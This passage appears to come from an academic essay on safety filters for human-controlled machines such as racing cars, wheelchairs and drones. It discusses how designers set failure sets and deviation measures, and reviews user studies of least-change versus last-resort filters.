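Oh and colleagues designed their racing filter to treat the other car as part of the environment. If they had treated it as an adversary, the filter would have had to allow for it swerving into the driver at any moment, which would have ruled out side-by-side racing and made overtaking impossible. They acknowledge that with this choice they cannot guarantee the absence of collisions. Their safe set also depends on the simulator's settings, which included ideal weather, no wind and tyres that never wear. I would not call any of this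 a mistake in a simulator, but on a real track somebody would have to defend each setting as an assumption.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their limit on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under their model, a self-driving car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. There would be no accidents if everyone followed these rules. The car does not have to prepare for everything a reckless driver might do. They argue that very defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

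Under this approach, the boundary of the safe set depends partly on what road users owe each other. That seems right for a filter that corrects a human driver, since drivers rely on the same expectations whenever they pass an oncoming car. But the filter will sometimes allow a command that ends in a crash because someone else behaved worse than the designer assumed.

Another way to relax the worst case is to accept a small probability of failure, usually written $\delta$. Hsu and colleagues think this suits a robot vacuum cleaner, which may bump into things as long as it does so rarely. They are warier of it for driving, where a system can look safe on average and still fail every time in some rare situation. In their paper on provably optimal reinforcement learning, Oh and colleagues insist that the probability of catastrophic failure be exactly zero, but it is zero only if the assumptions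 hold. Designers who work with worst cases therefore also accept some risk, whatever lies outside $D$, and it is harder to put a number on than $\delta$.

A filter can also adjust $D$ while running, for instance based on how nearby people behave. This usually makes the filter less restrictive, but Hsu and colleagues warn that it then usually loses its guarantee of permanent safety without further assumptions about those people. *Human-AI Safety* calls for "appropriate pessimism" about human behaviour but leaves open how much is appropriate.

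### Which harms belong in the failure set

*Human-AI Safety* separates a person's critical needs from their values. It treats the needs as constraints that the system must always satisfy while pursuing the values as an objective. Its examples of violated needs, bodily harm and irreparable financial loss, are severe.

The distinction is useful because safety is a constraint in the formula. A filter will change a person's command as much as it must to avoid a state in the failure set, however unlikely or slight the harm. So a harm belongs in that set only if avoiding it should always take priority over what the person wants.

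Serious injury to other people clearly qualifies, because they usually get nothing from the driver's choices and have not agreed to the risk. Serious injury to the driver is equally bad, but she may have reasons for accepting some risk of it. Dworkin's insurance argument supports overriding her mostly where the harm would be grave and irreversible.

Whether damage to property should count as unsafe is less clear. It depends on who owns the thing, what it is worth and whether anyone can repair it. Suppose the user of a powered wheelchair opens doors by pushing them with the footrest. If the designer has put all contact with objects in the failure set, the filter stops the chair in front of every door, and the user loses access to parts of the building just to prevent marks on the paint. Limiting the force or speed of contact instead would protect people and furniture from serious damage and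 still let the user open doors.

A safety filter should almost never treat discomfort as unsafe. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) compares its filter to someone who can overrule a student driver when safety requires it, and notes that the filter need not control the car well by other standards, such as comfort. Adding comfort as a constraint can make the filter worse at preventing crashes. Suppose the designer declares braking harder than 3 m/s² a failure because passengers dislike it. A car travelling at 10 m/s then needs 16.7 metres to stop within that limit. If a wall appears 12 metres ahead, the car could avoid it by braking at about 4.2 m/s², which it can easily do. But the filter counts braking that hard as a failure, so it finds no safe action.

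### Who should set the limits

The engineer who writes down $g$ and $D$ decides how much risk everybody runs, unless someone else does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle the numbers in their model early, in discussion with regulators. Hsu and colleagues expect that working out acceptable assumptions about other people, in driving and in robotic caregiving, will become a priority for regulators as well as engineers. Oh and colleagues describe the conditions under which a system must operate safely as a kind of social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. That description doesn't fit a driver who first encounters the filter on the track, because the parties to a contract need some say in its terms and the driver has had none.

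There is a good case for having a public authority set the limit on risks to others. Pedestrians can't adjust the filter in a passing car. The driver benefits from a loose limit that gets her home sooner, and the manufacturer may prefer whichever limit sells more cars or attracts fewer lawsuits.

When only the driver bears a risk, her claim to direct her own conduct favors letting her take it, and the mathematics allows this. In the racing filter, $g(x)$ is the smaller of the distances to the edge of the track and to the nearest other car. A driver on a track with wide, empty run-off areas could ask the designer to drop the first distance and keep the second. The filter would then let her slide onto the grass but still stop her from hitting another car.

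The designer would have to recompute the safe set, because avoiding one danger can cause the other. A manoeuvre that keeps a car off the grass may steer it into another car. The racing filter's networks took more than three weeks to train, so a manufacturer who used this method would probably offer a few tested settings rather than a continuous dial. Choosing among those settings would still be a much narrower power than switching the filter off, which would also remove the protection for others.

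Few risks fall on one person alone, though. A driver who leaves the track may endanger a passenger, and someone has to fetch her. If the car belongs to a racing school, the school may have to pay for repairs. These effects on others don't rule out letting her choose, but they limit the choice to cases where the burden on others is small or they have agreed to it.

A personal setting should also cover how much risk to accept, not the facts. The driver can reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of a crash to avoid constant corrections, but choosing 5 m/s² from a menu won't make a wet road grip better. If the setting mixes the two, she may think she is expressing a preference when she is guessing how well the tyres grip.

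### When every action is unsafe

Go back to the car that is 8 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second. Its safety value is −2, so no available action keeps it in the safe set. The least-change formula asks for the closest safe action, and there isn't one. If the software responds by letting the driver's command through, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second. If it brakes fully, the car hits at about 4.5. The driver would care a great deal about the difference, but the formula doesn't rank the two, because both actions violate the constraint. (A last-resort filter does have an answer here, since its fallback is defined as the action with the highest safety value, even if that value is negative.)

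The designer's caution can make this problem worse. If adding a possibility to $D$ shrinks the safe set, the filter will have no safe action in some states where it had one before, including in situations that would have ended well.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, propose a filter that keeps working in such states. They give every state a harm score, which is positive in the failure set and larger for worse violations, and train a network to predict the peak harm $Q(s,a)$ that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A second network, the filter itself, learns to make this quantity small:

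$$\lVert a-a_{\text{nom}}\rVert^{2}+\lambda\,\big[Q(s,a)+\delta\big]_{+}$$

Here $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the proposed action and $\delta$ is a safety margin (not the probability in the previous discussion). The brackets with the plus sign mean that the second term is zero whenever the action is safe by that margin. The number $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts relative to closeness to the proposal, and the researchers make it large. The filter therefore behaves much like a least-change filter if safe actions exist. If none exist, it moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an ideal filter, the harm exceeds the lowest possible by at most the squared distance between the two most different actions, divided by $\lambda$.

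In one test of the method, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to keep clear of a person, represented by a set of boxes. After a light push, the robot kept its balance and avoided the person. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. The commands came from a trained program, so nobody's autonomy was at stake, and few people would dispute that a robot should give up its balance to avoid falling on someone.

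Other comparisons are harder. To use this method in a car, a designer would have to put a broken leg, a wrecked car and a frightened passenger on one scale. Scoring by the peak also counts a brief severe violation as worse than a long moderate one. And a single scale leaves out who suffers the harm. Suppose a driver can no longer avoid a crash and steers for a hedge when a ditch would, on average, hurt her slightly less. If she is alone in the car, her choice deserves weight because she is the one who will bear the harm. It deserves no weight if she steers for the pavement to save her car, since she could hit pedestrians. A filter for people would need at least two scores, one for harm to the person in control and one for harm to everybody else, and would defer to the command only on the first.

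### Whether a fixed, published boundary is enough

A defender of these filters could accept most of this and still prefer a fixed boundary to a machine that judges each case. If the manufacturer publishes the failures, the assumed braking and the buffer, people can object before anyone has been hurt or overruled. Regulators can check that the product matches the description, and drivers can learn where the corrections begin. In their work on reinforcement learning, Oh and colleagues similarly argue that a clear operating envelope supports auditing and public trust.

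A safety limit can be hard to contest when it depends on a robot's estimate of what a person wants. *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (He, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2021) simulates a robot arm that a person pushes towards one of several regions. The robot estimates from the history of pushes which region the person wants, and it sets its safety constraints so that the arm reaches that region without passing through the others. If the estimate is wrong, the constraints can keep the arm out of the region the person wants, at least until further pushes change the estimate. Someone who complained about being held back would first have to find out which region the robot had estimated she wanted at that moment.

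The reply is therefore a good argument for publishing the assumptions, but it doesn't support any particular value. A published 5-metre buffer still keeps people from parking by the wall. Publishing also helps only if someone with the power to change the number has to listen to objections. A boundary can be public and fixed without being the same in all conditions. For example, a manufacturer could commit to 5 m/s² on dry roads and 4 m/s² on wet ones, and explain how the car detects which it is on.

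More seriously, publishing the failure set may not reveal the boundary between safe and unsafe. The failure set itself, "leaving the track or touching another car", is easy to understand. But the racing filter uses a neural network to judge how close a driver is to failure. The network takes in 133 numbers, including speeds, tyre slip and the curve of the track ahead, and no one can tell from inspecting it where the corrections will start. To give drivers something they could contest, the filter's designers would also have to publish its measured behaviour, such as the speed at which it begins to brake for each corner.

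## Measuring how far a command has been changed

A least-change filter picks the safe action closest to the command, so it needs a definition of "closest". In the example of the car and the wall, any sensible definition would have given the same answer, because the filter could change only the braking, and gentler braking was always closer to no braking. When a filter can change two controls, different definitions can select different actions.

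### Four smallest changes

Suppose a driver commands no steering and no braking with an obstacle ahead, and the car can avoid it by steering, by braking or by doing some of each. Let $s$ be the steering towards the clear side and $b$ the braking, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most the car can do. Safety requires

$$s+2b\ge 1$$

so a given amount of braking does twice as much for safety as the same amount of steering. Full steering with no braking is enough, and so is half braking with no steering.

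A deviation measure turns the changes to both controls into one number, and the filter makes that number as small as it can. Four common choices are:

- The sum of absolute changes, $|s|+|b|$, which adds up the changes and ignores their direction.
- The sum of squares, $s^2+b^2$, which is the measure in the usual formula. It treats one large change as worse than two changes of half the size.
- The largest single change, $\max(|s|,|b|)$, which ignores every control except the one that moved most.
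- Weighted squares, $w_s s^2+w_b b^2$, where the weights say how much a change to each control matters. Here $w_s$ is 1/4 and $w_b$ is 1, so steering counts a quarter as much as braking.

Each measure gives its lowest score, in bold, to a different safe action:

| Steering, braking | Absolute sum | Squares | Largest change | Weighted squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
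| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.60 | **0.20** | 0.40 | 0.170 |
| 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | **0.33** | 0.139 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.50 | **0.125** |

Minimizing the sum of absolute changes puts the whole correction on the brakes, because braking adds the most safety per unit of change, and leaves the steering to the driver. Minimizing the sum of squares divides the correction between the two controls in proportion to how much each one helps. Minimizing the largest change adjusts both controls equally, and minimizing the weighted sum of squares puts most of the correction on the steering.

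All four actions satisfy the safety condition exactly, so the condition gives no reason to prefer any of them. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, prove the general point: the guarantee that a machine stays in its safe set depends only on the constraint, so a designer can change the weights without weakening it. (If the brakes turn out to be worn, the actions that rely on them less will fall short by less. But a designer who worries about worn brakes should allow for them in the constraint, which protects the driver under every measure.)

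The driver may care a lot which action the filter picks. If she is squeezing between a cyclist and an oncoming van, she will probably mind a change to her steering far more than a change to her speed. With a lorry close behind her, she may mind the change to her speed more. Both are reasons to weight the controls differently, and neither can be derived from the safe set.

Leaving the weights out doesn't make the measure neutral, because the units then act as weights. Suppose an engineer records braking in m/s², from 0 to 5, and leaves steering on its scale from 0 to 1. The safety condition is physically the same, but the plain sum of squares now selects steering of 0.86 and braking of 0.34 m/s², about 7% of the maximum, compared with 40% before the change of units. The results of studies that report how far a filter moved drivers' inputs also depend on such choices. In the filter that Chaubey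 and colleagues built for human operators, the weights appear explicitly as a matrix in the formula. The designer chooses the numbers in it, and the mathematics requires only that every possible change to a command measure more than zero.

### How big a change is, or how many there are

All of these measures give the size of a change. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, count changes instead. Their assistant, a program that learns to help a person play a video game, scores 1 whenever it overrides the player and 0 when it doesn't, no matter how much its action differs from the player's.

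Counting interventions is practical because it doesn't require a formula for how similar two actions are. An earlier method did, and a designer had to write a new formula for each game. In one game, for example, the player lands a spacecraft by choosing among six combinations of engines, and it isn't obvious whether firing the left engine is closer to firing the right one or to firing neither. Counting also fits the view that some claims are against having a thing done at all, a view supported by the case of the refused blood transfusion.

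For the car 18 metres from the wall, the least-change filter and the last-resort filter each intervene once in the first second, but the last-resort filter brakes six times harder. Someone who judges only by the number of interventions has no reason to prefer the least-change filter, and may prefer the last-resort filter if its harder braking makes later interventions unnecessary.

Tan and colleagues try three ways of limiting the number of interventions. The first gives the assistant a fixed budget per game, after which it must accept whatever the player does. The second subtracts a penalty from the assistant's score for each intervention. The third adjusts that penalty automatically to aim for a target rate. The researchers say a user who chooses a rate of 0.1 is in effect saying "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time". That would be an unusually clear way for people to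 state what they want, but the assistant can exceed the target when it expects to gain enough by intervening, and in the tests it tended to intervene often whatever the setting. They acknowledge that this version can't serve a user who wants very few interventions.

A fixed budget does limit the number of corrections, but it would be dangerous in a safety filter, because a driver who had used them all would get no help in the next emergency. The games also used programs that imitated human players, for example by acting at random a quarter of the time. The results therefore show how rarely an assistant can intervene and still raise the score, but not whether people mind the number of interventions more than their size.

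Even the number of interventions depends on how an intervention is defined. *BlenDAgger*, a 2026 work on training robots by imitation, distinguishes an intervention step (a single moment) from an intervention (an unbroken run of such steps). At 30 commands a second, ten seconds of continuous correction count as 300 intervention steps but one intervention. *BlenDAgger* also measures the jump in the machine's action when an intervention starts and when it stops. A person might well notice that jump more than anything in between.

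### Inputs, paths and goals

A small change to an input can have a large effect on where a machine goes. Suppose a filter turns a drone's commanded direction by 2 degrees and the operator does not correct for it. After ten seconds, the drone will be about half a metre off course if it is flying at 1.5 metres per second, and about 5 metres off at 15 metres per second.

A designer could therefore compare paths. The Fréchet distance is a standard way to do this. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. *BlenDAgger* uses a version for paths made of separate points to compare a robot arm's movements during an intervention with movements in its training data.

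For a safety filter, it is hard to choose a path to compare the filtered path with. The path that the person's command would have produced may run straight into the obstacle, and nobody wants the filter to stay close to the last part of it. The designer has to guess how the person would have continued if she had seen the danger, which partly means guessing her goal.

The amount by which a safety filter changes an operator's input or path can be a poor guide to whether she reaches her goal. Suppose she is using a robot arm to push a plug into a socket next to a live terminal, and the plug goes in only if it is within 1 millimetre of the centre. She commands the centre, but the filter moves the tip 3 millimetres sideways to keep the body of the tool clear of the terminal, and the plug hits the rim. The same thing happens when she tries again. The filter could instead have lifted the tool 40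 millimetres, turned the wrist and brought the plug in from the other side. By either measure this second correction is more than ten times larger, but only the second lets her insert the plug.

The route to a goal matters as well as the goal itself. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a comparison of methods for navigating with a robot, participants complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own and approached the goal in ways they did not want. The goals were places to reach, and a robot that reaches the right place by an unwelcome route has still overridden part of what the person decided. Sometimes the route is the purpose of the trip, as when the user of a powered wheelchair goes the long way round a park.

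Users in another study objected to interference with both their inputs and their goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), twelve people controlled a robot with several kinds of help. They said that one assistant "often resisted their inputs" and another "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". A measure based on inputs would detect the resistance directly. A measure based on goals could miss the second problem, because a filter that has the wrong goal in its formula will score a harmful correction as helpful.

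A sensible designer would therefore rely on a goal measure only where the goal is fairly certain, perhaps because the operator has selected the socket on a screen. When someone drives through a town without entering a destination, staying close to their input may be cruder but safer, because it doesn't depend on guessing where they are going.

### Weighting changes by their effect on a task

Lin and Xu bring the purpose of an action into the formula without asking the filter to pursue a goal directly. They start from an action-value function $Q(x,u)$, a standard tool for training programs by reward. It estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting well afterwards. If the proposed action $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the best one for the task, it sits at the top of a hill, and any change to it moves downhill. The slopes may be steep in one direction and gentle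 in another. Their filter measures the steepness and uses it as the weights:

$$\min_{u}\ (u-u_{\text{ref}})^{\top}W(x)\,(u-u_{\text{ref}}),\qquad W(x)=-\nabla_u^2 Q(x,u_{\text{ref}})$$

The filter still selects only from safe actions. The matrix $W(x)$ is the negative of the hill's curvature at the top, and it can vary between states. In the steering and braking example, if a change to braking reduced task performance four times as much as an equal change to steering, the filter would use the weights used for the table's last column and select steering of 0.5 and braking of 0.25.

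If the hill is exactly quadratic, the weighted filter finds the best safe action for the task. Otherwise, the value lost is at most $L_2D^3/(3\mu^3)$, where $L_2$ limits how quickly the curvature can change, $D$ limits the weighted size of the correction, and $\mu^2$ is the least curvature in any direction. Doubling $D$ multiplies this bound by eight, so the method is best supported for small corrections.

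Whoever writes the reward or cost function decides what the weights protect. Lin and Xu tested their filter on a simulated four-rotor drone following a set path around obstacles. The cost combined tracking error with effort, with a weight of 10 on position errors and 0.1 on rotor thrust. The filter learned its value function from data that the drone's own control program had generated. Both the plain and the weighted filter avoided the obstacles, and the weighted one followed the path more closely near them. The task value came from the engineers who specified the cost, which is unobjectionable because the drone had no pilot.

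With a human in control, the same mathematics would assume that her command is the best action by the designer's standard, because the weights come from the curvature of the value function at its maximum. A driver who has slowed down to look at the sea is not at the maximum of a value function that rewards quick arrival. For her, speeding up would count as an improvement and slowing down further as a loss, and curvature alone describes neither. A designer could retrain the value function on her driving, but would then have to infer from her behaviour what she was trying to achieve.

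The weighted filter does protect the person giving commands in one way, because it leaves a command alone if it is already safe. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*. They contrast the filter with an earlier method by Gros and colleagues, which selects the safe action with the best learned value. Applied to a person, that rule would ignore her command altogether, even when it was safe, and always take the designer's preferred action. With task weights, the designer's preferences affect only commands that need correcting anyway.

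Zhang and colleagues observe that minimizing the change at each instant does not maximize success at the task. They still use the squared distance, but they retrain the program that issues the commands so that it learns to work well with the filter. The human equivalent would be a driver who learns to steer in ways that the filter won't spoil. People do adapt to machines in this way, but it seems strange to call a filter respectful because its users have learned to avoid triggering it.

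### Counting freedoms or valuing them

Public health ethics has a similar dispute about the least restrictive alternative. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, distinguishes two readings of it. On the quantitative reading, the least restrictive measure takes away the least freedom, measured roughly by counting the options that remain. On the qualitative reading, restrictiveness depends on whether a measure restricts especially valuable freedoms, much as Dworkin ranks restrictions by what a person loses.

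Byskov defends the qualitative reading, and his main example is persuasive. Being free to care for one's children matters more than being free to choose between two equally effective brands of washing liquid, so a policy that blocks the first can be worse than one that blocks many choices like the second. Isolation is likewise more restrictive for a patient who depends on relatives for daily care than for one who can look after herself. Byskov accepts that the number of options matters, but denies that it alone determines how restrictive a policy is.

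Plain distance between inputs is a quantitative measure in this sense, and so is a count of overrides. Neither distinguishes a 3-millimetre change that keeps a plug out of its socket from a 3-millimetre change in empty air. Weights are slightly closer to the qualitative reading, since they let a designer treat changes to steering as more important than changes to braking, but they still apply to controls. Byskov wants to protect capabilities, the real opportunities people have to do things or to be a certain kind of person. For a wheelchair user, these might include being able to get into every room of her own home.

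A filter could protect such opportunities by first ruling out any safe correction that blocks an action on a short list, such as passing through a doorway or leaving a room, and then choosing the smallest remaining correction. If every safe correction blocked something on the list, the filter would still apply a safe one. With this method, designers wouldn't have to express the value of entering a kitchen in degrees of steering. It works only if the machine can predict what a correction will block, which is much easier in a mapped house than on a street.

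The danger is that whoever writes the list may leave out choices that other people value. Byskov says that people who hold his view might accept a ban on sugary drinks in public institutions, because buying such drinks is assumed not to be a valuable choice in itself. Plenty of people who buy them would disagree. A designer could just as easily decide that a driver's detour or a wheelchair user's third circuit of the garden has no value, and then assign no penalty to blocking it. The quantitative reading guards against this to some extent, since a change counts against the filter whatever anyone thinks of the person's purpose. For that reason, I would keep a plain distance in the formula and use the list only to add protection for things the user has named, never to reduce protection for anything else.

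### Learning the measure from users

One reply is that designers should learn the measure from what users say they mind, rather than choose it themselves. In the simplest version, a designer shows a driver pairs of safe corrections and asks which she would have preferred. If she prefers steering of 0.5 with braking of 0.25 to braking of 0.5 alone, and a weighted sum of squares describes her preferences, then steering must have less than three-quarters of the weight of braking. A few more answers would narrow the range.

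Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, learn from users in a related way. The operator flies a drone with a stylus that can push back against the hand. A least-change filter calculates a safe command, and the difference between that and the operator's command becomes a force on the stylus. The drone still follows the operator's own command. Afterwards, the operator replays the flight and marks moments when the push should have been stronger or weaker. The software then adjusts how early and how firmly it pushes for different kinds of obstacle.

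In a simulated flight, this brought the software's forces closer to those the operator wanted, reducing the average squared error by 23.1%. Most of the error remained, partly because the operator's edits varied from moment to moment while the software could adjust only a few numbers. In a demonstration with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third. The software produced roughly that pattern, which a single weight for everyone would not have captured.

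But the operator could edit only the strength of the push, while the software kept the direction the filter had calculated. An operator who wanted the drone to slow down when the filter pushed it sideways could not express that preference. A deviation measure determines this direction by weighing changes in steering against changes in braking. Zhang and Tron use the plain squared distance throughout and learn the settings of the safety constraint, which affect how soon the filter responds.

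Designers can learn even less about the measure from ratings of whole systems. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, eleven of the twelve participants preferred the researchers' assistant, but it also inferred goals better, so the ranking can't show how much they minded changes to their inputs. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes earlier evidence that how much help people want depends on how accurately the machine predicts their intentions and how hard they find the task. Weights learned with a good predictor may therefore be wrong for a worse one. The same paper reports higher average satisfaction with manual control than with full automation, although automation took significantly less effort, so designers can't use ease as a substitute for asking users.

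Some people will have little to report. Expert participants in *Robot Trajectron V2*, who could already do the task smoothly without help, noticed few differences between the methods. Someone who has used a restrictive wheelchair for years may no longer try the doorways it stops them from entering, and so may never think to complain about them. To find such losses, a designer has to look at both what annoys people and what they can no longer do.

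Designers should still ask drivers which corrections they prefer, because a driver knows better than the designers whether she would rather lose some speed or some of her steering. Her answers are better evidence when she compares corrections she has seen in full. If she rates only how much in control she felt, she will rate a large correction she didn't notice above a small one she felt in the wheel, and a filter trained on those ratings will learn to choose the large one.

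## Late overrides and early small corrections: what user studies found

In a study of 83 people by Oh and colleagues, drivers in a racing simulator felt more in control with a filter that corrected them often and lightly than with one that stepped in less often but took over completely. Chaubey and colleagues had 66 people steer a simulated robot through a maze with and without a least-change filter, and participants felt more in control with the filter. Both studies are large for research on shared control, and both seem to support the least-change rule. How much they support it depends on what the filters did, and the racing filter departs from the plain rule in two ways.

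### How the racing filter chooses a correction

Thirty times a second, the racing filter looks for the action $u$ that solves

$$\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{human}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x,u)\ge\gamma V(x)$$

Here $V(x)$ is the safety value defined earlier, and $Q(x,u)$ is the smallest margin the car will have if it takes action $u$ and then acts as well as it can. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the plain rule. The drivers in the study had a filter with $\gamma$ set to 0.7, so a single action could use up at most 30% of the remaining margin.

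The car and the wall show how much earlier this makes the filter act. A car that rolls at speed $v$ loses $v\,\Delta t$ of margin between one command and the next, where $\Delta t$ is the time between commands. The filter therefore makes its first correction when the margin $m$ satisfies

$$m<\frac{v\,\Delta t}{1-\gamma}$$

At 10 metres per second and 30 commands a second, that is 0.33 metres of margin with $\gamma$ at 0, and 1.1 metres with $\gamma$ at 0.7. The second filter starts less than a tenth of a second sooner. It also brakes differently. With $\gamma$ at 0, braking goes from nothing to nearly full within a command or two. With $\gamma$ at 0.7, it reaches about two-thirds of full after a tenth of a second and nearly full after a third of a second. In this example, then, $\gamma$ mostly turns a jolt into a short ramp. (A racetrack is less tidy, because drivers approach corners with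 the throttle down and the filter relies on a neural network's estimate of the margin.)

The constraint on the margin is the first departure from the plain rule. The second is in how the filter searches for an action. Instead of comparing all safe actions, it tests 2,000 points on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback action, which comes from a network trained to avoid failure as well as it can. Its output is therefore always a mixture:

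$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

The filter uses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies the constraint. A last-resort filter fits the same formula, but its $\lambda$ can only be 0 or 1.

Because of this shortcut, the correction may not be the smallest safe one. In the earlier example, the driver commands neither steering nor braking, safety requires $s+2b\ge1$, and the smallest change by the sum of squares is steering of 0.2 with braking of 0.4. With full steering and full braking as the fallback, the line search would give one-third steering and one-third braking. With full braking alone as the fallback, it would give half braking and no steering. The fallback would therefore determine how the correction is split between steering and braking, although the driver had no part in choosing it.

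Oh and colleagues had a good reason for the shortcut. When they searched the whole range of actions, the filter's safety record was unsatisfactory, because the network that estimates $Q$ makes mistakes and a wide search can pick an unsafe action that the network rates as safe. Staying on the line to the fallback adds a second source of information about what is safe. However, the filter made the smallest change only in that direction, which may be larger than the smallest safe change overall.

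### How the researchers chose γ

The researchers first chose $\gamma = 0.7$ in an informal trial among themselves because it felt smooth and gave a strong sense of agency. They then replaced the human driver with a program trained to overtake, and tested ten values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.9 for ten minutes each. As $\gamma$ rose, the ride became smoother, but the average change to the program's commands grew.

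So the filter follows the command less closely to improve comfort. Oh and colleagues say that $\gamma$ doesn't affect the safety guarantee and that they tune it for agency, comfort and satisfaction. But under the argument from respect, a filter should alter a command only as far as safety requires, and part of this filter's correction serves comfort. A driver might well accept that trade if offered it, but in the study the researchers made it for everyone.

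To compare the ten settings, they combined three measurements: the change to the commands, the jerk (how abruptly the car's acceleration changes) and the difference between each executed action and the one before it. They rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and added them with equal weight, and a $\gamma$ of 0.7 gave the best total. Two of the three measure comfort, so comfort counted twice as much as closeness to the original commands. If closeness had counted for half, a lower $\gamma$ might have come out best. The test is also limited because the driver was a program, and a person might get annoyed or drive differently after a jolt.

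### Eighty-three drivers at Silverstone

The participants drove a simulated BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit with a real steering wheel and pedals, against a slower Mazda that they could try to overtake. The typical participant was an ordinary driver. The three groups averaged between 2.17 and 2.28 on a five-point scale of experience, where 2 meant driving but no racing.

Everyone drove three times. The first session was a five-minute baseline without assistance. In the second, which lasted ten minutes, 29 people had the least-change filter, 29 had a last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. All had heard only that they might receive AI assistance, so the unassisted group served as a check for a placebo effect. The third session was another five minutes without assistance. Both filters used the same trained network to estimate danger, and both showed on-screen arrows when they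 intervened.

After each session, participants rated a positive and a negative statement on each topic. For the sense of control, the positive statement was "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and the negative one was "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted".

The table gives the results for the second session. A significant difference is one that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups did not really differ.

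| | Least-change filter against no filter | Least-change filter against last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures per minute | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
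| Sense of control | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Reported smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Measured jerk | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The least-change filter was clearly safer than unassisted driving, and drivers who used it had almost no failures. Most of the benefit came from keeping the car on the track, and the difference in collisions was not significant. Oh and colleagues suggest this was because they had not trained the filter to treat the other car as an adversary, and because unassisted drivers who overtook in unsuitable places often went too fast and slid off the track instead of hitting the other car.

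The satisfaction result is harder to interpret. Participants rated statements such as "Overall, I am happy with how the race went", and people are happier with a race in which they don't crash. The least-change filter group gave higher ratings than the unassisted group, but this could reflect the crashes they avoided as much as approval of being corrected. The comparison with the last-resort filter is more informative because failures did not differ significantly between those two groups, so people probably did prefer the way the least-change filter intervened.

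Drivers also rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than unassisted driving. This result deserves little weight because the positive and negative statements about predictability should have measured the same thing, but people's answers to them barely agreed. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement that researchers usually want above 0.70, was 0.175 for predictability. It was 0.716 for the sense of control and also just above 0.70 for smoothness and satisfaction.

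### More frequent corrections of smaller size

The least-change filter altered commands during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. But the average change to the driver's input was significantly smaller with the least-change filter, at 0.184 compared with 0.305.

These averages appear to include the time when the filters were not intervening. If so, dividing each one by the share of time its filter intervened gives an average change during interventions of about 0.61 for the least-change filter and 1.55 for the last-resort filter. Each of the three controls runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible change is about 3.5.

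The last-resort filter therefore interfered less by a count of overrides like the one Tan and colleagues use, but more by the size of the changes. Oh and colleagues argue that size is the better guide, because psychologists understand agency as the match between what someone intends and what happens, and a match can be better or worse. The drivers' ratings fit this view, since the group with more frequent but smaller corrections felt more in control.

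The drivers' ratings matter more than the figures for input change. A least-change filter is designed to keep the action close to the command, so it should score well on that measure, but the drivers could have given the opposite answers.

How often such a filter intervenes also depends on the driver and their goal. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) put a least-change filter in a full-sized car and told a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor. The filter kept the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor in every session, at accelerations close to that of gravity. To do so, it changed the driver's commands 84.1% of the time. When the car was near the edge of the safe set and the filter was intervening, it steered the same way as the driver only 12% to 37% of the time. The smallest safe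 change can therefore be to steer in the opposite direction, if the driver is determined enough. Sahin and colleagues did not report how the driver felt about this.

### Which difference between the filters mattered

The two filters in the racing study differed in several ways besides how much they changed drivers' commands, and any of these differences could explain the ratings. The study therefore doesn't establish that drivers like having their commands changed as little as possible.

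The filters also differed in timing. The least-change filter started to act while some safety margin remained, whereas the last-resort filter acted only once the estimated margin was gone. The least-change filter could also make partial corrections and ease into them, while the other switched straight to the fallback. That fallback was rough because the researchers had trained it without any reward for smooth driving. A last-resort filter with a gentler fallback might have received better ratings while overriding the driver's command just as completely.

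Two more groups of drivers would have helped separate these explanations. One could have used the least-change filter with $\gamma$ at 0, which starts at almost the same moment as the last-resort filter but still makes the smallest correction it can find. If those drivers had also felt more in control than the last-resort group, the size of the correction would be the likely reason. The other group could have used a filter that replaced the whole command but started as early as the one with $\gamma$ at 0.7. Without these groups, the study supports this particular combination of early, gradual and partial corrections over a late and abrupt override. It gives much less support to closeness to the driver's command on its own, which is what the least-change rule requires.

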